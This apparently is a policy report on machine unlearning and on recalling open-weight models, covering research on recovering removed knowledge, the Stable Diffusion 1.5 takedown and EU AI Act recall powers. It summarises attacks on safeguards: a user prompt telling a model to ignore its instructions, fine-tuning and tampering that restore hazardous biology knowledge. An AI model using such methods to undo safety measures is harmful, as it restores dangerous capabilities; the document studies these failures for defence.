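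Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next as it processes text. Training pushes the activations for text in the forget set towards a random direction at certain layers, so the later layers receive little useful information. It also keeps the activations for text in the retain set close to those of the original model. Training does both by minimising the sum of the two squared distances.

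Image generators need a different version because they work by removing noise. They start from a random pattern, then repeatedly predict which part of the picture is noise and subtract it. The prediction depends on the prompt, so comparing predictions with and without a word such as "violence" shows how that word steers the picture. A common form of concept erasure retrains the model so that the word steers the picture away from the concept.

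Some methods leave the weights unchanged and act while the model is running, for example by changing the prompt or filtering the model's reasoning. *K-Bench* notes that these preserve general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. They are little use for open-weight models, since whoever runs the model can remove them. They can also fail when left in place. In *DUET* (2026), standing instructions to withhold information about Harry Potter cut a model's score on questions about the books from 40.0 to 4.5, but the score returned to 37.6 when a user's prompt told the model to ignore its instructions. Training the same behaviour into the weights held up much better, with the score rising only from 6.0 to 7.3. However, this comparison used a prompt, which is a much weaker test than further training.

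### Hidden or removed?

A model that stops answering questions about a subject may have lost the information or may still have it in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell these apart. They used sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years in which various 20th-century events took place. They applied unlearning to all the facts in a set, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and asked it about the remaining fifth. Since the retraining didn't teach the model those remaining facts, if it could answer the questions, the answers must still have been in its weights.

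The researchers tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. They tuned each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. For facts learned in the model's original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning did not prevent this recovery. With RMU, much of the knowledge of dates came back even when the researchers applied the method strongly enough to ruin the model's other abilities.

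Most of the knowledge was still there, but the 88% figure slightly overstates how much came back, because each question had four possible answers and guessing would get about 25% right. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, 88% of that would be about 62%, which is roughly four-fifths of the way from 25% to 70%.

Deeb and Roger found one exception, in facts learned through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model on the random birthdays of invented people, then tried to remove that information. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the model recovered less than 35% of its accuracy, which is not far above guessing. RMU still left most of the information recoverable. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse. A developer who finds private records in its fine-tuning data may therefore have a better chance of removing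 them than one who finds them in the original training data, though the evidence comes from a single artificial dataset. The result also means that tests using invented facts can make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger describes current techniques as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal". One reader of the post objected that the test might be too strict. If someone removed everything a model knew about Harry Potter, the gap might be so distinctive that the model could fill in the rest from a few examples. Roger replied that a gap so easy to fill would give little assurance against deliberate misuse. The objection is also weaker for isolated facts such as dates, because the surrounding knowledge doesn't indicate the missing year.

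Other groups have reached similar conclusions with different methods. Deeb and Roger cite work by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, who also found that unlearned models were vulnerable to attacks that should fail if the information were gone. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biological knowledge from another version of Llama 3, and saved the model at eight stages of each method. Adding one model published by another team gave them 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 kinds of attack, five that used only prompts and six that altered the model's weights or activations.

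The table shows some of the results. The biology scores come from a multiple-choice test on which guessing would give about 25%. The last column measures how well the model gives long answers to ordinary questions, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Biology score | After the strongest tampering | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 0.13 |
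| RMU | 26% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting, which also works on a model's activations, lowered the biology score almost to the level of guessing and hardly affected ordinary answers. A developer who tested the model only with questions might reasonably have released it. Attacks that used only prompts brought the score back up to 28% at most. But no more than 16 steps of fine-tuning raised the score by more than 30 percentage points for every method that had kept the model useful. Che and colleagues worked only with models derived from one version of Llama 3, so the exact numbers may not carry over to others.

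TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, was the exception. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents it as the first method to withstand the paper's own demanding tests. Che and colleagues partly confirm this, since only one of their nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's biology score by more than ten points. However, the model often struggled to write fluently, and it is much easier to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's answers when the model answers poorly in general.

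Unlearned knowledge can also return without anyone trying to restore it. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues showing that unlearning can fail under quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits. A likely reason is that unlearning often changes the weights only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. For example, a weight that moves from 0.4312 to 0.4298 is still 0.43 when rounded to two decimal places. People routinely compress open-weight models, so a developer who tests only the full-size version may miss the failure.

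### How much fine-tuning can the best methods withstand?

Casper and colleagues reviewed the evidence on how long such safeguards last. Standard methods usually fail within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Inventors of new defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other people have tested them, the best have lasted only several hundred steps. Inventors tend to test against the attacks they designed the defence to stop, whereas an attacker can try others. The methods that last longest also tend to do the most harm to a model's general knowledge and fluency.

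The number of steps is an imperfect measure of safety because, as Casper and colleagues point out, even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining suitable training data may be harder for an attacker, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. It may be a small one, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that people can reverse unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. They add that people who know how to fine-tune a model can often reverse the removal of a concept such as "abuse" from its internal representations.

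More recent results are not much better. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simple, well-known attacks without fine-tuning raised protected models' rate of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Training a new model from the unlearned one

The most promising response to these failures is to train a model with fresh weights to copy the unlearned model's behaviour. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether perfect behaviour would be enough to make a model forget. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on the English alone to represent ideal unlearning. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both languages.

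When the researchers trained both models on Korean again, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Although its behaviour had changed, its weights still held much of what it needed for Korean. No test of the models' answers alone could have revealed this difference between them.

They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. A model with random weights has no hidden knowledge of Korean, and it can pick up very little by imitating a model that shows none. This kind of training is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models.

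In practice, a developer has no English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress the unwanted ability, then distilled the result into a new model. This made relearning much slower, and in some cases nearly as slow as if the model had never seen the material. How well it worked depended on the quality of the unlearning. In a similar experiment on removing multiplication and division, RMU produced a poorer teacher model because it damaged addition and subtraction more and suppressed the unwanted skills less.

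Distilling into random weights means training a whole new model, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. Their method, called UNDO, sets the starting weights to

(1 − α) × (unlearned weights) + α × (scaled random noise).

If α is 0, the new model starts as an exact copy of the unlearned one. If α is 1, it starts from pure noise. The developer can choose a value in between, and higher values make the knowledge harder to recover but take more computing power. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60 to 80% of the computing power that retraining took, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels.

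These are the best results so far for removing an ability after training, but most come from small models and simple skills. The main language model had 100 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as gpt-oss-120b. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also makes unlearning more robust on a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. But even 60% of the cost of retraining a leading model would be an enormous sum for a developer to spend correcting a model it gives away.

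The benefit of successful removal also depends on the material. If a model has truly lost a patient's record, it cannot relearn it from someone who does not have the record. But much hazardous knowledge is in textbooks and scientific papers, so users can supply it again. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them well when given a relevant document. Many images can also be supplied again. In Creţu and colleagues' filtering experiment, a little further training was enough for an image generator to draw a character absent from its original training data. Even perfect unlearning would only have returned the generator to the state of a model never trained on that character.

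### When the old version is still available

Even perfect unlearning would protect only the people who adopted the new version, as with any correction to an open-weight model. It would make a hospital or school less likely to download a model that recites private records, and it would give people who build derivatives a cleaner starting point. But someone who wants the harmful material could use the old file without having to reverse the unlearning.

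Publishing a corrected model can even expose the removed data. Wu and colleagues tested this with exact unlearning, which people had considered the safest kind. They fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, on several collections of text. To remove a tenth of each collection, they fine-tuned the original model again without it. The old and new versions therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned from the removed text, and the differences between their predictions gave clues to its contents.

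For each removed passage, Wu and colleagues assumed that an attacker knew the first half and wanted the rest. When they tested Phi-1.5 on news articles, the new version alone reproduced the rest exactly in 0.4% of cases and the old version alone in 10.1%. Using both versions raised this to 22.4%. Llama 2 had memorised more to begin with, and using both versions raised its rate less, from 38.4% to 43.8%. In general, using both versions helped most when the old one had memorised the text only moderately well.

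Wu and colleagues then made artificial medical notes and assumed that the attacker knew a few details about a patient, such as a name, a date of birth or the date of a visit. The attacker recovered a complete record in 14% of cases using only the old version, in none using only the new version, and in 21% using both. In this experiment, publishing the corrected version therefore increased the risk to patients if attackers already had the old one.

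An attacker would need to have saved detailed outputs from the old version of a hosted model before the developer replaced it, but for an open-weight model, a copy of the old file is enough. Many people will have kept a copy for innocent reasons, for instance because they fine-tuned the model.

The defences that Wu and colleagues tried did not solve the problem. Adding unrelated text to the new version's training data, up to ten times as much as they had removed, reduced the leak only slightly. Adding random noise during training worked better, but the amount needed left the model barely more useful than before fine-tuning. When LAION faced a similar problem in repairing its list of links, it hid the suspect ones by removing millions of others. That would probably work less well for a model. Removing more text made little difference to the attack's success, because the attacker starts with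 the opening of a particular passage and does not need to find it among the other removed text.

This result may not extend to full retraining, because Wu and colleagues redid only the fine-tuning, so both versions started from the same base model. If a developer retrained the base model from scratch, chance differences between the two runs might hide the traces of a few missing documents, but the experiments did not test this. Until someone does, a developer who wants to remove private records could reasonably leave them out of its next full model and avoid publishing a lightly corrected copy of the current one. People who download the current version would still get the records, so the developer would have to weigh the harm of waiting against the risk of drawing attention to what it removed.

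## What does taking a model off hosting sites achieve?

A corrected model protects few people if the old version is still easy to download, so the obvious next step is to take the old version down. The best-documented case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B. Its main download page disappeared in August 2024, but the same file was still available on other pages in 2026.

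### From warning to removal

Most of the dates come from the case study *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* by the child-safety non-profit Thorn and the ABC News report *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

- October 2022: Runway, a New York company, released Stable Diffusion 1.5. It built on earlier work with a research group in Munich, and the company Stability AI supplied the computing power.
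- June 2023: Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that offenders were using the model to make abuse images.
- 20 December 2023: Thiel's Stanford report on LAION-5B called for sites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible.
- August 2024: David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why the model was still public.
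- 29 August 2024: Runway deleted the model from Hugging Face.
- 30 August 2024: Runway described the deletion as a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that it had not actively maintained. Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" still in circulation.
- 2026: Copies remained on other Hugging Face pages.

The model was heavily used until its removal. Harris and David Willner's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024) cites a count of more than six million downloads from Hugging Face in a single month, which made it the site's most popular image generator. At that rate, it would have been downloaded about 50 million times between Thiel's report and the removal. Many of those downloads would have been automated systems fetching the same file again, but the delay gave anyone who wanted a copy plenty of time to get one.

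Runway's reason for deleting the model is unclear. Hugging Face told Harris and Willner that it had not removed the model itself. Thorn thinks Runway was probably responding to Harris and Willner's questions, though nobody has confirmed this. The timing supports Thorn's view, since Runway left the model up for eight months after the Stanford report and deleted it within days of hearing from Harris.

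Runway's explanation did not mention abuse images, so people who looked for the model afterwards learned nothing about the problem. One of them thought the missing page was a licensing fault and posted about it on Hugging Face's forum in aki0327's *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*. The user needed only that one post to find a replacement, because a reply explained that the original page no longer existed and named another "with the same content". Nobody in the thread mentioned the training data.

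### Copies on other pages

Civitai, another popular site for sharing image models, kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives. A spokesperson told Harris and Willner that the company did not know what data the model had learned from and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. But the model's public description names LAION-5B as training data, and Thorn and Stanford had published evidence of misuse more than a year earlier. Civitai had also signed child-safety principles in April 2024 that included limiting the distribution of models that produce abuse material. Thorn found no sign that GitHub had removed its copy either.

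Other users put the model back on Hugging Face. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page offers an "archival re-upload" and links to a file on a third account, which it describes as "hash-identical" to Runway's. The page says the model is being kept for technical and accessibility needs, such as testing old models. Another mirror, flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, says it is a copy of the deprecated Runway page and reproduces most of the original documentation. It warns that LAION-5B contains adult material but doesn't mention that the dataset contained abuse images.

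ZXC172's page recorded three downloads in the preceding month, and flishh's displayed no figure. The difference between three downloads and six million doesn't show that demand collapsed, because ZXC172's page sends readers elsewhere for the file. Downloads of the copy named on the forum and of the archive that ZXC172 links to would be a better measure of demand.

Users also move banned models to other sites. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that pressure from payment processors led Civitai to ban models designed to imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. If another site has looser rules, a ban mainly changes where people get a model.

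DeepInfra, a cloud company that ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own servers, did not have this problem. According to DeepInfra's *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5*, the company replaced the model with a newer one because few customers were using it. DeepInfra still accepts requests for the old model but redirects them to the replacement, much as OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users back to the earlier GPT-4o.

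### How a host can find copies

The simplest check compares file hashes, which are fingerprints that match only when two files are identical. LAION used hashes to find abuse images, and Hugging Face could easily use them to find every exact copy of Runway's file on its site.

Any conversion defeats the check, even if nobody is trying to evade it. ZXC172's page also links to a version that stores each weight with fewer digits and has an extra label at the start of the file. Either change alone would produce a new hash. Another page, also titled *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, has the weights in four variants for Apple computers. All of these files would produce much the same pictures as Runway's, but none would match a list containing only the original hash.

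Deleting the original model removes only one of several sources, because other users routinely convert models into formats that suit different machines. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined one large group of altered language models on Hugging Face and found that other users had repackaged them an average of 2.4 times each. Three accounts had made 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies, so a host could deal with many of them by contacting a few busy accounts. The rest were spread across about a thousand other accounts.

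A host can recognise a converted or fine-tuned copy by comparing its weights with the original model's. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually changes each one only slightly. Suppose that four of the original weights are 0.43, −0.12, 0.88 and 0.05. After fine-tuning, they might be 0.44, −0.12, 0.86 and 0.05. In a model trained separately from random numbers, the weights in the same positions might be −0.31, 0.67, 0.02 and −0.54. A match as close as the fine-tuned copy's is practically impossible by chance across millions of weights. Rounding the weights to compress the model makes the match less exact but does not erase it.

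Researchers are developing several similar methods. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) describes a way to sort language models into families using gradients, which measure how a model responds to small changes. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) presents a method intended to verify a fine-tuned model's claimed ancestry. Similarity alone does not show which of two models came first, a problem that *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses. The order matters to a host because a fault in the parent's training data affects the child, but a fault introduced by fine-tuning the child does not affect the parent.

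These methods have limits that better measurement won't remove. If someone distills a model into a new one that starts from random weights, the new model's weights won't resemble its parent's, even if it behaves similarly. A merged model resembles several parents, so the host has to decide how much resemblance to a bad parent is too much. And a host can scan only the files on its own site.

Ancestry also can't identify every model trained on a particular dataset, because unrelated models may have used the same data. To find them all, the host has to rely on what uploaders declare. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name their training datasets in the field provided. If Hugging Face had searched that field for LAION-5B in 2023, it would probably have missed most of the models trained on it.

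### Warnings and restrictions fade with each copy

Developers often attach conditions to a model instead of removing it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with a licence from the OpenRAIL family, which allows free use but forbids certain harmful purposes. A developer could similarly warn people about bad training data with a notice on the model's page. But a derivative inherits the model's weights without its page, so the new uploader has to write out any conditions or warnings again.

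Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. In October 2025, they collected details of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face and used the names, tags and descriptions to identify about a million links between parent and child models. They then picked out 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and checked the licences of their 133,812 descendants.

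The share of descendants that still displayed such a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. After n steps, it was roughly

0.5^(n/1.31).

By this formula, about 59% of children, 35% of grandchildren and 20% of great-grandchildren still display the restriction. Xu and colleagues also examined whether an outsider could tell from public information which conditions applied to a model, taking its ancestors into account. The share of models for which this was possible fell unevenly, to 26% after six steps and 9% after seven. The researchers call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because, for at least 80% of models beyond it, there is too little evidence to tell which conditions apply.

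Some uploaders replace strict licence terms with looser ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when a derivative's licence differed from Gemma's, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's use restrictions. Developers drop restrictions even more often when they build a model into an app. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that licences written specifically for machine learning are kept in only 4.2% of such cases.

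Xu and colleagues measured only whether restrictions were visible, so a restriction that has vanished from a page may still legally bind the user. Their figures probably understate how hard it is to trace harmful data, because they could only follow links between models that uploaders had left some evidence of. A model whose uploader concealed its parent would not appear in the family tree.

They compared the results with PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software, where each package lists the other packages it needs in a form that software can read. Strict licence terms also weakened there over the first two steps but then largely stabilised, so openness alone doesn't explain the collapse on Hugging Face.

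The researchers then simulated three rules that Hugging Face could impose. Two filled in a missing licence by copying it from the model's ancestors. Neither moved the horizon when applied to fewer than half of the models with missing information, because many model families had no usable licence upstream to copy. The third required every model to have a declared licence, with a restrictive one as the default. This moved the horizon from 7 steps to an average of only 8.5 when half of the models complied, and to about 20 when three-quarters did, with a wide range of uncertainty.

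Xu and colleagues conclude that a hosting site needs to keep its own record of which models were derived from which, without relying on uploaders to cooperate. Such a record would also help with harmful data. With one, Hugging Face could have attached a warning to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and displayed it on every known derivative.

### How Hugging Face applies its rules

Hugging Face can remove models under its content policy, which ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face content policy* summarises. The policy bans all sexual material involving minors, requires users to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate such material, and lets the company delete files and suspend accounts.

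Hugging Face does act on some reports. While preparing its case study, Thorn found what appeared to be a copy of the original LAION-5B list on the site and notified the company, which contacted the uploader and later disabled access. But a list containing links to abuse images is a relatively clear violation. Models are harder to judge because, as *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) points out, a model can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool. A host can judge content by what it shows and a tool by its intended purpose, but neither test works well for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Any abuse images it retains are not visible in the file, and Runway did not design it for abuse.

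Hugging Face's treatment of models for cyberattacks suggests that a model's stated purpose matters a lot to whether the site removes it. Its policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, in the newsletter Transformer, 11 November 2026). In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October, Hugging Face took down one that its uploader had explicitly marketed for attacks. Another version of the same base model, from the same uploader but with a less explicit name, stayed up. So did models from other people that openly advertised the same purpose, so the page's wording cannot be the whole explanation. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others.

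Removing a model's safeguards does not prove that anyone designed it for crime, and some people who remove them argue that they are only making models answer questions. But the inconsistency extends to clearer cases. An earlier Transformer article, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, found dozens of models on Hugging Face for making pornographic images of named celebrities. These models plainly broke the policy and were easy to find.

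Scale is part of the difficulty. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026), but its staff can act on the most popular models without examining every one. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of the site's nine top image tools undressed a woman when given a plain prompt.

A host could test what a model can do instead of relying on its description. Testing whether a model can produce abuse images carries legal risk. In July 2026 researchers announced a method that may avoid this risk by checking a model for harmful abilities without generating any output, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

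Such a test would force hosts to choose a standard. Harris and Willner want sites to remove models "known to be trained on CSAM" and models capable of producing it. Thorn takes a similar position, but would let the models return once their developers had rebuilt them without the abuse images. The second standard covers far more models, because Creţu and colleagues found that filtering the training data does little to stop people from giving an open-weight generator this ability later. A host applying it to every model with that potential would have to remove most capable open-weight image generators, and rebuilding Stable Diffusion 1.5 on clean data would probably not make it eligible to return.

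### Who stops using the model?

Supporters of removal mostly accept that it can't reach committed offenders, but they argue that it affects people who would use a model if it were easy to find but wouldn't search for it on a hidden forum. The cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward made this point to Stokel-Walker about attack tools, saying that determined criminals could strip out a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from offering the result to everyone. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the arrival of open image generators in 2021 and 2022 as a major change because it allowed people without technical skills to misuse them. Making such models less convenient to get might therefore deter some of these people.

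Removal also disrupts people with no harmful intent. Many programs automatically download a model from an address written into their code. When Runway deleted its page, programs that relied on it could no longer download the model, and their developers had to choose a replacement. This was a good opportunity to move them to a safer model, but without a warning, they had no reason to do more than change one line of code to point to a mirror.

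Another argument for removal does not depend on how many people stop using the model or on whether abuse falls. Harris and Willner contend that even innocent use of the model revictimises the children whose pictures helped to train it. Thorn notes that those pictures shaped the weights, and so shaped everything the model produces. On this view, a host should stop supplying the model even if every offender already has it.

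Sceptics reply that removal least affects the people who cause the most harm. Thorn reports that the most popular tools for making abuse images in the dark-web communities it studies are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on adult pornography. Hobbyists made most of these versions, and their users don't need Runway or Hugging Face. In December 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 models on one dark-web forum, including some that generated likenesses of identified victims. Many such models are small add-on files that adjust a base model, and they are easy to share privately and run offline. An add-on doesn't work without its base model, so scarcity of the base model could in principle be a small obstacle, but forum members can share the base model too.

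The Foundation's analysts identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. This increase came after Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the removal did not end the problem. But that model makes still images, so newer models must account for most of the growth in videos. The figures show that removing one old model can have only a limited effect when offenders have others to choose from. They do not measure how many people the removal deterred.

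Thorn's data is also inconclusive. In June 2023, photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in a sample of offender communities, and around 1% in a later check. Over the same period, the share of AI images that looked photorealistic rose from 66% to 82.8%. Nobody has compared similar communities with and without access to a removed model. Thorn recommends publishing figures from before and after each measure, partly because many hobbyists doubt that such measures work.

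Removal may hurt honest researchers more than offenders, because researchers are less willing to use an unofficial copy. The work on memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion required access to the model, and anyone repeating it needs the same weights. A host could meet much of this need by giving the weights to researchers who apply for them. This would be worthwhile only if the host also dealt with the open mirrors, because researchers have little reason to apply for a file they can download freely elsewhere on the site.

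### Estimating the harm that remains

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what each side's argument depends on. Suppose that people use a model for 36 months, that it does the same amount of harm each month, and that the developer discovers the problem after six months. Without any action, another 30 months' worth of harm follows. If a takedown immediately cuts use by 70%, and harm falls in proportion, the amount left is

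(36 − 6) × (1 − 0.70) = 9 months' worth.

True revocation would leave none, although it could not undo the first six months.

| What happens at month 6 | Harm still to come |
|---|---|
| No action | 30 months' worth |
| Immediate takedown, harm falls by 70% | 9 |
| The same takedown, but eight months late | 14.6 |
| Immediate takedown, use falls by 70% but harm by only 20% | 24 |
| True revocation | 0 |

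The third row uses Stable Diffusion 1.5's eight-month delay. Eight months pass at the full rate and the remaining 22 at 30% of it, which gives 8 + 22 × 0.30 = 14.6. The harm is therefore more than 50% greater than it would have been with an immediate takedown. The delay may add more harm than this, because people have more time to save copies and the eventual takedown then reduces use by less. It may also add more if most use comes in the first year or two, as it does with many models.

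The fourth row represents the sceptics' case. If the people who give up are mainly casual users responsible for a fifth of the harm, even a large fall in downloads prevents little harm. For abuse images, this row could be closer to the truth than the second, because offenders readily share models with each other. For a model that recites private medical records, the second row may be more realistic, since much of the danger comes from curious or careless people who happen to be using it and have no particular reason to look for it once it becomes hard to find.

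A takedown also achieves less if people switch to another model. If half of the people who give up Stable Diffusion 1.5 do the same harm with a different generator, a takedown that cuts its use by 70% reduces total harm by only 35%, which leaves 19.5 months' worth. People can't switch models to extract a patient's record that only one model has memorised. Hosts could begin to replace these guesses with evidence by publishing download counts for a removed model and its known mirrors before and after the removal, though the counts would miss anyone who already had the file.

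## Can a regulator or a court recall a model or order its destruction?

Hosting sites mostly decide for themselves which models to remove, but regulators and courts can compel a company to act. In the United States, they have ordered several companies to destroy models built on data those companies should not have used. Such an order works if the company holds all the copies. With an open-weight model, the order would bind the developer but not other people who hold copies, unless another law applies to them.

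### Recall under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly allows a regulator to seek the recall of a model. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it. The page defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A provider is anyone who develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. A deployer is anyone who uses a system, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

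Both definitions concern AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. The weights inside a chatbot app are a model, and they become part of a system, the app, only when someone adds components such as a user interface. A separate provision, on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, allows the Commission, the EU's executive body, to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Article 3 doesn't define recall for a model, so the Commission would presumably use the definition for systems.

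That definition fits a downloaded file badly. Suppose the Commission asked OpenAI to recall gpt-oss-120b. Returning the file to OpenAI would achieve nothing, because the sender would still have a copy. Taking the model out of service would depend on each holder choosing to delete it. Disabling it would require the checker that downloaded weights lack. OpenAI could not cancel people's permission to use the model either, because the Apache 2.0 licence grants an irrevocable copyright licence to everyone who follows its terms.

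OpenAI could still delete its own page, ask hosting sites to remove mirrors, publish a warning and write to the cloud companies that run the model. Since the definition covers any measure aimed at the result, these steps might well count as a recall even if most copies survived. They would also have some effect, because a hospital or bank would probably stop using a model that its developer had recalled at the Commission's request.

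Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that refuses one risks a fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine gives a developer good reason to take the steps it can, but it doesn't apply to a third party who ignores the developer's warning.

### Which models does the power cover?

The Commission would also need grounds to act. Article 93 lets it require measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The clause on recall does not repeat that condition and requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. But the basic duties on general-purpose models, listed in the Commission's *General FAQ*, concern documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training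 content. None forbids training on medical records or working passwords, so a developer could meet them all and still release a model that reproduces someone's diagnosis, though doing so might break data protection law.

Small models may fall outside the power altogether. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The published documentation for Stable Diffusion 1.5 gives a training time of 150,000 hours on A100 processors, each of which can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. The upper limit is therefore

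150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23.

Training usually achieves less than half of a processor's maximum speed, so the compute actually used was probably below 10^23 operations. The Commission can still classify a model trained with less compute as general-purpose if it is versatile enough. But the best-documented example of a released model trained on abuse images is close to the threshold and may not count as general-purpose.

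The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, but not OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was released on 5 August 2025.

The Act exempts some open-source developers from certain duties, but not from Article 93. According to the General FAQ, developers who publish the weights under a genuinely free licence and do not charge for the model need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. If they are based outside the EU, they also need not appoint a representative there. They must still publish a training summary and have a copyright policy. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the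 Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The exemption makes a recall harder in practice because the Commission has less documentation to examine and, if the developer is outside the EU, no local representative to contact.

### Who is responsible for a modified copy?

In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) treats the developer who uploads a model to a repository as the model's provider, not the company that runs the repository. A recall request for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI uploaded to Hugging Face, would therefore go to OpenAI.

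Someone who modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if it took more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, that means more than 3 × 10^24. Fine-tuning normally takes a tiny fraction of that, and merging two models may involve no training at all. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test.

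This threshold spares hobbyists and small firms a lot of paperwork, but it means that most derivatives have no provider of their own that the Commission could send a request to. The original developer did not make them and usually has no control over them. Even a modifier who passes the threshold has to document only the modification and any new training data, so the paperwork need not mention harmful material that came from the base model.

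The amount of computation is also a poor measure of danger. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning can restore hazardous knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining the threshold with a test of whether the change introduces or increases a risk. Under their test, someone who restored that knowledge could count as a provider, however little computing they used. The threshold may change, because the guidelines are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

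Hacker and Holweg also argue that people who substantially modify a model should count as manufacturers under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and so may have to compensate people harmed by a defect. This liability may persuade a business to replace a faulty model, but it would have little effect on an uploader whom the victim cannot find or who has no money.

### What the Commission has done so far

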